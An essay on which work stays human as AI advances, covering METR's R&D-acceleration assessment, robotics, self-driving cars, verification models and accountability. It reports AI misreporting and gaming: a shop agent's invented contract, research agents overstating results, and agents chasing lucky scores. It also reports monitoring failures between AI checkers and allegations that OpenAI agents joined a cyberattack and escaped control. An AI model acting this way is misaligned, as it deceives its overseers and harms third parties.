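METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment.

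That conclusion rests partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. An outsider would need that analysis to tell whether researchers' judgment is a bottleneck.

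Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if models are improving twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods. If only the methods are advancing faster, they must be advancing perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing grows no faster than before, then

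speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

so researchers would have to be working four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra settles on about ten times, with a great deal of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

A tenfold speedup would limit how much of the work unaided human judgment can take up. Suppose that deciding what to try took a fraction f of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI has made everything else instantaneous without speeding up the deciding. The researcher can then work at most 1/f times as fast as before. To work ten times as fast, either deciding must have taken no more than a tenth of the researcher's time, or AI must have sped it up too. In both cases, people's judgment would slow research much less than one would expect from the failures of agents working alone.

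But the estimate of ten deserves little weight, because it depends on an assumption about computing that nobody outside the company can check, and staff often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

Other estimates of the overall speed-up are lower. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's assessment. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether the models' judgment is improving as quickly.

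### Is the gap in judgment closing?

On one reading of this evidence, AI is improving at judgment as it did at programming, a few years later. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI not improving at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. He says that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on the harder ones but take longer. He adds that skills models learn on checkable tasks partly carry over to others. He acknowledges that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

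The other reading is that judgment differs in kind from execution, and that more training of the present sort won't produce it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had the criticism they needed but failed to use it. The agents in *rTaste* gained nothing measurable by choosing among their own experiments. More computing power also can't shorten a two-year wait to see how customers respond.

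The first reading seems more likely, though its timetable is doubtful. Judgment improved very quickly in *TasteVal*, where feedback was fast, which would be odd if machines lacked some special faculty. Slow feedback is also a problem for people. The coffee-parts owner has seen only a handful of products succeed or fail, and her judgment comes from those cases and from what others have told her. People can learn from so few cases because they learn efficiently on the job, which current models do badly. Better continual learning would therefore threaten this role too. Nobody yet has enough repeated measurements of judgment where feedback is slow to say whether the lag is two years or ten. METR could help settle this by repeating the same test-design task every six months.

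Whether people hand over judgment also depends on whether they can tell good judgment from bad. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research on hard-to-check questions can look convincing while containing serious errors that both people and AI agents miss. A firm that can't detect such errors might hand decisions to a machine too early because its proposals read well, or keep a person in charge for years after the machine had become better because nothing in the firm's records would prove it.

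### An economist's first job and last

Jason Furman titled a November 2026 essay *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last.* His first and last government jobs were both at the Council of Economic Advisers, which he joined as a staff economist in 1996 and chaired under President Obama from 2013 to 2017.

A staff economist mostly answers other people's questions, such as how many workers a higher minimum wage would affect or what happened to employment after the last increase. The economist finds the data, makes the estimates and writes a memo that a busy person can follow. A colleague can check most of this work in an afternoon, and current AI agents can do much of it.

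The chairman has to decide which questions should reach the president this week, and what to recommend when the evidence is thin. Feedback on such decisions is very slow. Economists still disagree about whether the 2009 stimulus was too small, seventeen years later. A machine would have few cases to learn from, as a human chairman does. This part of the job is capability-based, and a machine might one day do it better.

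Other parts of the job depend on who holds it. The president chooses the chairman, the Senate confirms the choice, and a congressional committee can ask the chairman to defend the administration's policy in public. A machine would not gain that standing by making better forecasts.

Yet even the chairman only advises. An economist can estimate how many jobs a policy would create and how much it would raise prices, but deciding how much inflation to accept for those jobs requires judging whose hardship matters more. In a democracy, that decision belongs to someone voters can remove, however good the advice is.

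### Where goals come from

People who think humans will always direct AI usually have this last kind of decision in mind. They argue that a plan can only be good or bad for some purpose. An agent can explain that grinders will earn more than espresso machines, but if the owner asks why she should want to earn more, it has to appeal to something she cares about, such as security or time with her family. A chain of instructions between machines, however long, has to begin with someone whose interests count. That person is the principal, on whose behalf the others act.

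This part of strategic direction does not depend on skill. A machine with perfect judgment would be better than the owner at working out how to get what she wants, and perhaps even what would make her happy, but it would still be working for her.

The argument is about what ought to happen and does not guarantee that it will. An agent can pursue a goal that nobody chose. Owen and Bye's agents, for example, were asked for a useful technique but pursued lucky scores instead. The argument also assumes that machines have no interests of their own that matter morally. If some AI systems could suffer or lead a good life, goals could properly come from them too, and people would have to share the role of setting goals.

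A more practical reply is that the principal may end up deciding very little. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn them mainly from how people behave. Suppose the coffee-parts firm faces 1,000 small decisions a month, and the agent asks the owner only when it is unsure what she would choose. In the first month it might ask her about 200. Each answer makes her easier to predict, and after a few years it might ask about only five, while still following her wishes in the rest.

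The law already allows a trustee to manage money entirely for the benefit of a small child who has no say in the decisions. Having interests that count is therefore enough to make someone the person the work is for, but not to put them in charge of it.

Defenders of a continuing human role can answer that people are still working out what they want. The owner found out that she liked repair work when she repaired a grinder. An agent that predicted her choices from her earlier ones might have kept her selling gaskets, and nothing she did would have shown that it was wrong. An agent that infers what people want also affects what they come to want, because it picks the options they see. So she has a good reason to keep making some decisions herself, even ones that the agent would predict correctly nine times out of ten.

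This gives her a reason to want the role, but it doesn't mean she couldn't give it up. Many people would happily let a machine choose their insurance, and some would let it choose their career. How much they decide themselves will depend on how much they enjoy deciding, how far they trust the machine and how much a mistake would hurt them. A minister could also drift into signing whatever the machine proposes, which would be harder to excuse because a minister decides for other people.

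Setting goals is also not a job in the usual sense. A firm's owner receives its profits because she owns it, and if she sold it, the buyer would gain the right to choose its direction. Customers set goals too whenever they order something, and they pay to do it. People could keep setting every goal in the economy without anyone earning a wage for it. The argument therefore supports a lasting role for people as the ones the work is for, but those with no property and no wages would have few ways to get machines to act on their goals.

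## Matching plans to the physical world

Whatever goal the owner of the coffee-parts firm sets, her plans have to fit the state of the warehouse, including its wet pumps and leaking roof. Work depends on the physical world in three ways. Someone has to find out the facts, such as how many pumps are dry. Someone has to act on them, by moving the pumps and mending the roof. And some processes run at their own pace, such as a sealant curing, a coffee harvest or a clinical trial.

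Waiting for physical processes can't give people a role, because it slows people and machines alike. Sealant takes just as long to cure whether a person or a camera is watching it. A long clinical trial does keep people employed, but they are paid to examine patients and give injections. A lasting role would therefore have to come from observing the world or acting in it.

Machines are closer to taking over the observing. A fixed sensor detects only what somebody thought to measure. The owner found the leak by walking past, but she would have had to suspect one before she bought a moisture sensor. Machines can now move around and look too. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of what robots could do in February, describes a $29,000 drone that inspects boilers and mine shafts by itself. The review explains that moving around is easier than handling things because small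 errors matter less. A robot that is 10 centimetres off course can still cross a room safely, but it would miss a glass it was reaching for.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was hard or impossible. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that AI might do a firm's accounts long before it can pack a box.

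Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Sight and movement have been evolving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. The older skills are so well developed that they feel effortless, so people underestimate how much computation they take. People also can't explain how they catch a ball or tie a shoelace by feel, so early programmers had no method to copy.

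A more recent explanation is a shortage of data. Language models learn from billions of pages that people had already written. Data for robots comes from a robot doing a task or from a detailed simulation, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, points out that both are slow and expensive. Robots also can't learn by trial and error as freely, because their mistakes can break things, whereas a coding agent can write a thousand faulty programs overnight at little expense.

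None of these explanations implies a permanent barrier. Evolution took a long time to produce hands and eyes, but engineers don't have to repeat the process, and companies can collect the missing data. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, has had about 100 humanoid robots working up to 17 hours a day under remote control, partly to record what their operators do. The paradox is also a generalisation from striking examples, not from a survey of all human skills. Machines have since become good at much of the seeing and moving around that Moravec thought difficult, though using their hands remains the hardest thing for them.

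### What robots can do in late 2026

Robots do best in warehouses, where firms can design the building around them and the work changes little from day to day. Rivière and Denain found that robots used commercially to pick and move goods were over 99% reliable. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows items on shelves, works at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't handle something. A humanoid robot from the company Figure sorted packages on a conveyor belt for an hour with about 95% accuracy, but took roughly four times as long as a person.

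Homes are much harder because the things in them keep changing. The best-known figure, a 12% success rate, comes from simulated robots. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a summary of the AI Index, reports it as robots' success rate on "real household tasks", and Margondai and colleagues cite it as evidence of a human advantage in physical work. The full AI Index traces the figure to the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in which software controls a virtual robot in virtual homes. The tasks are real only in the sense that researchers chose them by asking people which chores they wanted robots to do.

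The figure is also out of date. He, Ye and colleagues, whose system came second in the 2026 challenge, list the official results for both years in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of household tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Time allowed, compared with the average person | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Tasks the winner fully completed | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Winner's score, with credit for partial success | 0.26 | 0.68 |

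The winner's success rate almost quadrupled in a year, although the robots had less time. But the teams could train their systems on 200 recordings of people doing each task, so the results don't show how well a robot would do a chore it hadn't been trained on. Performance also varied from one attempt to the next. The system that He and colleagues built completed 41.2% of the tasks in the official test. The figure would have been 79.5% if they had counted only its best result on each version of each task in their own trials. A robot that can usually do a chore on at least one attempt, but fails more often than it succeeds, still needs somebody to watch it.

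Tests on physical robots also show rapid but uneven progress. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and its partners, reports a 58% success rate on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, compared with 27% for a widely used earlier model. The researchers also had a robot make filter coffee, which took about four minutes. When it failed at one step in handling the filter, trying again worked 14% of the time. Adding a component that took account of what had just gone wrong raised the success rate to 94%.

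In Rivière and Denain's review, one company's robots folded T-shirts and shorts correctly 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75% of the time. Another company's robots had folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers, who accepted 99% of them. No general-purpose robot had tried to cook a complete pasta dish. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without retraining.

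Humanoid robots get the most attention, but they have little record of actual work. Figure's earlier model spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. The AI Index found that most makers' milestones were still plans. Prices range from $4,900 for a basic model by the Chinese company Unitree to about $130,000 for Figure's latest.

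### Patel's remote-control argument

Patel thinks that robots, like AI office workers, lack the ability to learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he points out that people need very little training to operate existing robots remotely and do useful work with them. If a person can fold laundry through a robot's cameras and grippers, the robot's body must be good enough for the task. And a machine that learned as people do wouldn't need data from a thousand homes to pick up a dish. He concludes that robotics is "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem".

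His argument suggests a way to measure what is missing. A researcher could compare a person doing a chore by hand, the same person doing it through a robot, and AI doing it through that robot. The drop in performance when the person switches to the robot would come from the robot's body, and any further drop would come from the AI.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge provides some evidence about the AI's share. Stanford (2026), which runs the challenge, supplied 20,000 recordings of people doing the 100 tasks by operating the virtual robot remotely. People could therefore do every task using the same robot body with which the best software succeeded less than half the time. The recordings don't show how often people failed.

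Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, found that changing only what controls the robot can make a large difference. They had GPT-6 Astra control the virtual robot on 14 tasks, starting each attempt from a saved practice session. It scored 0.64 on average, with partial credit, while the controller they had trained for the challenge scored 0.11. They chose those tasks because Astra had already done better on them in trials, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on a random selection. This kind of control is also very slow. Another team's system, described by He and colleagues, used Astra on all 100 tasks and completed 37% of them. It took over 400 minutes per task, including preparation, whereas the people in the recordings took about six.

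One objection to Patel's argument is that many robots have little or no sense of touch. A person repairing a grinder can feel a screw starting to go in crooked, but a remote operator using such a robot can't, and neither can an AI. The difficulty comes partly from the robot's body, and a simulation may not reveal it. Robots also have practical limits that learning won't remove. According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery.

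Another objection is cost, since a firm that uses remote control has to pay for both the robot and its operator. If remote work were nearly as good as being there, more firms would probably hire people in poorer countries to operate robots in rich ones. Several Japanese companies are working on remotely operated robots for shops and warehouses, but the practice is still rare. Patel claims only that people can do useful work this way, and that work could still be too slow or unreliable to pay for itself.

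He seems largely right about carrying, tidying and sorting, but less so about fine repairs. Jobs that consist of the first three tasks are less protected than they appear. Once a system learned to control existing robots well, its developer could copy the software to all of them, and the packers might lose their jobs soon after the office staff did.

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, makes a much stronger claim for a permanent human advantage. He argues that the nervous system connects people to physical reality in a way that nobody can manufacture or simulate, and that only beings who can suffer fully understand the harm their actions cause. This argument concerns ethics and who should lead, and has little bearing on most physical work, because a machine doesn't need to feel pain to count pumps or avoid running someone over.

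### The left turn

Driving is the best test so far of the claim that physical work would stay with people. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane reasoned that computers followed rules, so they could take over tasks that people knew how to reduce to rules. Their example of work that would be very hard to automate was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to judge the speed of approaching vehicles, watch for pedestrians and guess what everyone will do next. Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind this.

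Their view looked sound at the time. In March 2004 the American military's research agency, DARPA, offered a million dollars to any team whose driverless vehicle could finish a course of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle travelled less than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google began a driverless-car project in 2009, and in 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

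Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down all the rules of driving. Engineers instead trained software on large amounts of recorded and simulated driving, so it learned patterns that no driver could have described. The mistake was to assume that a machine can't do what people can't explain. Any argument that a worker's job is safe simply because their know-how is unwritten makes the same mistake.

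Waymo had about 2,500 cars in late 2025. It now has 4,000 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It wants 8,000 by the end of this year, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The service operates in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided around 11 million driverless rides in 2025.

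A 2025 safety study by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars now drive about 50 million miles every three months, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Reported crashes of automated vehicles in the United States have risen, often exceeding 80 a month by 2025, but the number of vehicles has also grown.

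The cars still have limits. Stanford HAI notes that companies have mostly operated in places with good weather. Waymo's Denver service, which opened to paying passengers in September (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), will test how the cars handle snow. The cars are also not always efficient. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) shows from state data that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

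People also help the cars from a distance. If a road is blocked, for example, a car can request advice from a remote assistant, but the software still does the driving. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 of these assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. At that ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 assistants, while 20,000 ordinary taxis would need 20,000 drivers, so people would keep a role but far fewer of them would be needed. The cars also need cleaning and repair, but so do ordinary taxis.

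### When software gives the orders

In remote assistance, people help software when it gets stuck, but in other arrangements software plans the whole job while people observe and do the physical work. The shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's office, described earlier, worked this way. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and could email Andon Labs for physical help. Andon Labs staff came by to fill the fridge.

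The experiment also showed how wrong an agent can be about the world. Claude claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. It later told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Unlike the people in the office, Claude had no way to see that nobody dressed like that was coming.

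Waymo has paid people for even smaller tasks. Its cars can't drive off if a passenger leaves a door open, so in early 2026 the company ran a trial in Atlanta that paid DoorDash delivery workers to close the doors. One worker was offered $6.25 to go to the car and another $5 once the door was shut. Waymo said its future cars would be able to close their own doors, so new hardware would end this job without any advance in AI.

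RentAHuman, the service through which agents book people for errands, lets any agent hire people for this kind of work. There is little sign yet that agents need many people. A *Wired* reporter who offered his services in February 2026 earned nothing, and most of the work he found was publicising AI start-ups. Demand may grow as more firms use agents, but more agents will also be able to use a camera or a robot instead.

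### Whether the role is worth having

Physical work as a whole provides far more jobs than these errands, and it has held up well so far. Dominski and colleagues list the need for physical presence as one reason people may keep an advantage over AI. They found that between 2023 and 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell in the occupations where AI had advanced most, mainly office and customer service jobs. The number held up in healthcare and service occupations, where exposure to AI had risen little.

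Whether these jobs remain good depends partly on whether workers still do the thinking. A plumber earns more than someone who carries pipes because the plumber works out what is wrong. If an agent can diagnose the fault through a phone camera and explain each step, plumbers' pay may fall, as it can in any job when software takes over the hardest part. Displaced office workers competing for these jobs would push pay down further. Physical work could then satisfy the weak reading of a permanent niche for years but give little support to the middle one. Jobs that still require workers to make difficult decisions on the spot, such as nursing a frightened patient, would be more likely to pay well.

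### The price at which the role ends

The cost of a robot limits what a firm will pay a person for the same work, just as the cost of compute does for office work. The highest price worth paying for a robot is roughly

P = T × (N × (w − c) − M)

where T is the number of years it lasts, N is the hours of human work it replaces each year, w is the hourly wage, and M is its yearly upkeep. The remaining term, c, is what the firm pays people to correct the robot's mistakes for each hour of work it replaces.

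Suppose packers earn $20 an hour and handle 60 items an hour. A robot lasts three years and costs $3,000 a year to maintain, and a person needs five minutes to correct each failure. If the robot takes four times as long as a packer but runs 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, it can replace 1,500 hours of human work a year. The coffee-parts firm might have only ten hours of packing a week, or 520 hours a year.

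| Items the robot handles correctly | Highest price worth paying in a busy warehouse | Highest price worth paying at the coffee-parts firm |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | none | none |
| 95% | $58,500 | $14,400 |
| 99% | $76,500 | $20,640 |

At 75% reliability, the firm shouldn't use the robot even if it is free. Each hour of packing it replaces creates 15 failures, which take a person 75 minutes to correct. Above about 95%, reliability matters less and the amount of work matters more. These figures are illustrative, but they fit how robots are used now. On the same assumptions, a robot that was 99% reliable and as fast as a person could replace 6,000 hours a year and be worth up to $333,000. Rivière and Denain estimate that Stretch, a robot that already unloads boxes in large warehouses, costs $300,000 to $500,000.

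The price of robots alone therefore doesn't explain why people still do most varied physical work. The Norwegian company 1X advertises a household humanoid for about $20,000, which would be cheap enough for the coffee-parts firm if the robot could do 99% of the packing correctly at a quarter of human speed. Nobody has shown that it can. Once such a robot exists, people might keep the work by accepting lower pay. At the coffee-parts firm, pay would have to fall only to about $19.60 an hour, because there isn't enough packing to keep the robot busy. In the busy warehouse, it would have to fall to about $6.80, below the US federal minimum wage.

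## Checking machine work and answering for it

If the coffee-parts firm buys a robot that packs 99% of orders correctly, somebody has to find the other 1% and refund any customer who gets the wrong part. In a small firm one person does both, so people often treat them as a single role. Checking is capability-based, so the firm should give it to whoever catches the most errors for the money, which may be a machine. Answering for the result is largely status-based. The owner, rather than the packer who inspected the box, owes the customer a refund, even if she never looked inside it.

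### A model in which checking is scarce

Catalini and colleagues argue that people's capacity to check machine work will limit how much the economy gains from AI. Their model compares two costs for each task. In its simplest version,

cost to automate = i / K

cost to check = w × t / S

On the first line, i is how hard the task is to automate, and K is computing power combined with the knowledge available to machines. On the second line, w is an expert's hourly wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. More computing power lowers the cost of automating a task but not the cost of checking the work.

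The calculation multiplies the wage by the waiting time on the reasoning that whoever approves an investment is responsible for it until the result comes in, even though nobody pays an expert to watch it for five years. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result.

A firm uses an agent when the cost to automate is below the wage. It pays for a check only if the check costs less than some budget B, so it can afford to check work only when

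t < B × S / w

Suppose an expert earns $50 an hour and has five units of experience, and the firm will spend up to $20 on a check. The firm can then check any work whose quality becomes clear within two hours. If the expert had half the experience, the limit would be one hour.

The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples and percentages here are invented.

| Zone | Can agents do it cheaply? | Can people afford to check it? | Example | Share of tasks |
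|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Sending invoices | 40% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Choosing gaskets that may crack in two years | 40% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Freeing a seized grinder by hand | 10% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Winning a café chain's trust | 10% |

Agents can do 80% of these tasks, and people can afford to check 50%. Catalini and colleagues call the 30-percentage-point difference the measurability gap. The share of tasks that agents do unchecked is larger than the gap, at 40%.

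Firms use agents in the runaway risk zone because they keep the savings, while other people often bear much of the cost of a failure. One of the paper's examples is software that passes every test but contains a hidden security hole. Another is an automated hedge fund that earns steady returns by taking a risk that shows up only in a crash. The model measures the damage as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

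where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people check, and τ is how closely agents follow what people want, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, half of the agents' work goes unchecked. If τ is 0.9, then 5% of their work uses up resources without giving people what they wanted. Using twice as many agents would double the loss, and the firm's sales figures might look excellent until the gaskets cracked.

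### Experts who train their replacements

In this model people gain experience by doing routine work, and lose it if they stop practising. In the long run,

S = (routine work + simulated practice) / d

where d is the rate at which experience fades. If agents take over half of the routine work and no other practice replaces it, experience eventually falls by half, and so does the longest wait for results that a firm can afford. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. The fall in hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fits their account, although it can't show whether there will be too few experts later.

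They also describe a "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an agent, the correction becomes training data. If the owner explains why a certain gasket will crack, the next agent may spot the problem without her. Experts as a group would do better to keep such knowledge to themselves, but an expert who refuses the work loses the fee to someone with similar knowledge.

Simulators could replace some of the lost practice, as they do for pilots. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because a machine can learn any task that a simulator can reproduce perfectly. They identify three remaining human roles, each of which they call "precarious": checking and insuring agents' work, settling conflicts between values, and handling problems for which past data is no guide. In reply to Restrepo, they insist that "humans will indeed be missed" because an economy without human checkers would go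 wrong, but they don't promise that people will remain better at checking than machines.

One weakness of the model is that it is theoretical, and nobody has estimated its main quantities from data. Another is that it makes checking human partly by definition. Once a machine can measure a check, as with a software test, it counts as ordinary execution under the model, so the only checks left are those machines can't do. In an extension of the model, experts' pay also rises faster than their speed, so more experienced checkers cost more per check. Training more experts could still help by lowering their pay, but the simple formula doesn't show by how much.

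### Using AI to check AI

Firms will be tempted to have a second AI system do the checking because it costs so little. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker trained on much the same material as the agent will have the same blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its work and the checker misses a tenth of ordinary mistakes. If the two systems fail independently, 0.5% of the work contains an undetected mistake. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots and misses four-fifths of its mistakes, the figure is 4%, but the firm may still believe it is 0.5%.

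The model includes a large penalty for this overlap, but the size of the penalty is an assumption. A firm can reduce the overlap by using a checker from another developer, or by giving the checker evidence that the agent didn't have, such as a photograph of the packed box. Using a checker that isn't a language model can remove most of the overlap, and mathematicians now check many proofs this way.

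### Proofs that nobody has to read

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof by fixed rules, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. If the kernel accepts a ten-thousand-line proof written by an AI, nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is valid.

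The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), which applies Lean to the mathematics of estimating models from data, an AI assistant helped write the code, the kernel checked the proofs, and the researchers reviewed the statements against their original results. Mistakes in a statement are easy to make. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a carelessly written theorem about differences can be provable without being the theorem its writer intended.

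AI systems are also starting to compare formal statements with their originals. In *FaithSieve* (2026), a language model scores a formal statement on whether it keeps the same objects, assumptions and direction of implication as the original. *AIProver* (2026) uses an agent that lists and fixes every mismatch it finds. *M2F* (2026), which translates whole textbooks into Lean, uses AI reviewers only to sort the statements, because the reviewers can make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the statements. A human expert compares every theorem to be proved with its source. In the latest round for the textbooks, though, the expert found nothing to change. If later rounds also find nothing, the human check will be hard to justify as a way of catching errors.

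The remaining question is what the original writer intended. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined 54 formal statements that were valid Lean but that reviewers had rejected as unfaithful to the original. Lean proved that four of them were logically equivalent to versions that human reviewers had accepted, so people's judgments of faithfulness are not entirely consistent either. In another case, the original statement was false as written. Human reviewers had accepted a literal translation, while the rejected version added a condition that made the statement true. Whether that addition was a mistake or an improvement depends on what the writer wanted.

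Machine-checked proof is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that checking must always stay human. Catalini and colleagues accept this, and count mathematics as a case of "easy verification", where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Their argument concerns work that is slow or expensive to check. The method also works outside pure mathematics. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, did what its specification required. But they had to write the specification first and assume that the hardware worked. Nobody has written a comparable specification of what makes a grinder "fit to ship", and a proof about the grinder's design would not reveal a loose wire in the particular grinder on the bench.

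People may also read proofs for reasons other than catching errors. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) argues that a yes-or-no verdict on a proof leaves out the ideas other mathematicians need to build on the result. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) think that human understanding would be worth having even if AI produced and checked every result more reliably than people could. They suggest that universities or governments might pay people to keep discoveries comprehensible, but they don't forecast that such jobs will exist.

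### Four things people want after something goes wrong

Suppose a machine checks every grinder and one of them catches fire anyway. Better checking makes fires rarer, but it doesn't settle what happens to the customer whose kitchen has burnt. Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips explored a similar question in 1994 by surveying 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical injuries. The respondents wanted an explanation, compensation, someone to be held to account, and changes that would stop the same thing from happening to others. These match the functions of accountability fairly closely: explaining, compensating, being deterred by penalties, and putting things right.

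Explaining what an agent did depends more on good records than on a person. An agent can list every message it sent, and may give the order of events more accurately than its owner can. Its account of why it acted is less trustworthy. Agents that Epoch AI tested on research, for instance, wrote reports that overstated their results. The customer may also ask why the firm let an agent approve grinders at all, and only whoever made that decision can answer. Zhu and colleagues argue that an accountable party needs enough understanding of the matter to meet its responsibilities, access to the evidence, and the authority to act on it. They add that future institutions may divide these responsibilities differently, so their argument doesn't depend on people keeping authority over everything AI does.

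Compensating someone for harm requires only a person or company with the money to pay. If a grinder ruins a customer's kitchen, an insurer can pay for a new kitchen without having met the customer, and it can usually pay more than the worker who packed the grinder. Companies already compensate people for what their software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

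Deterrence is harder. A penalty deters somebody who calculates the odds if

p × F > g

where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty and g is the gain from breaking the rule. If a firm saves $1 million by skipping a safety test and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. A firm with $2 million in assets can't pay that much, so the threat of a fine won't be enough. Prison can still deter its manager, who has years of freedom to lose however little money the firm has. This is the best reason for wanting a human being somewhere in the chain, though it applies to whoever decides to skip the test and gives no reason to punish a junior employee who clicks "approve".

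The machine itself needs less deterrence than a person would. Societies threaten people with punishment partly because nobody can reprogram them, while a developer can retrain a faulty agent or switch it off. This approach depends on finding and correcting the fault, which developers can't yet do reliably, but punishing the agent wouldn't make the fault easier to find.

Putting things right can mean repairing the damage and changing the system so that it doesn't happen again. Both require control over the grinders and the agents, which a company can have. Putting things right can also mean acknowledging a wrong. An agent can write a good apology, but it gives up nothing by sending one, and many people would take it as an insult. Someone who wants the owner to acknowledge the wrong face to face is asking for a person.

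### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days in July. The defendants are two organisations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and the state didn't sue any individual.

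The suit still pursues all four functions of accountability, and explanation is one of the main disputes. The state says that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts and other material that was already public. OpenAI has published technical and independent reports on the attack. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

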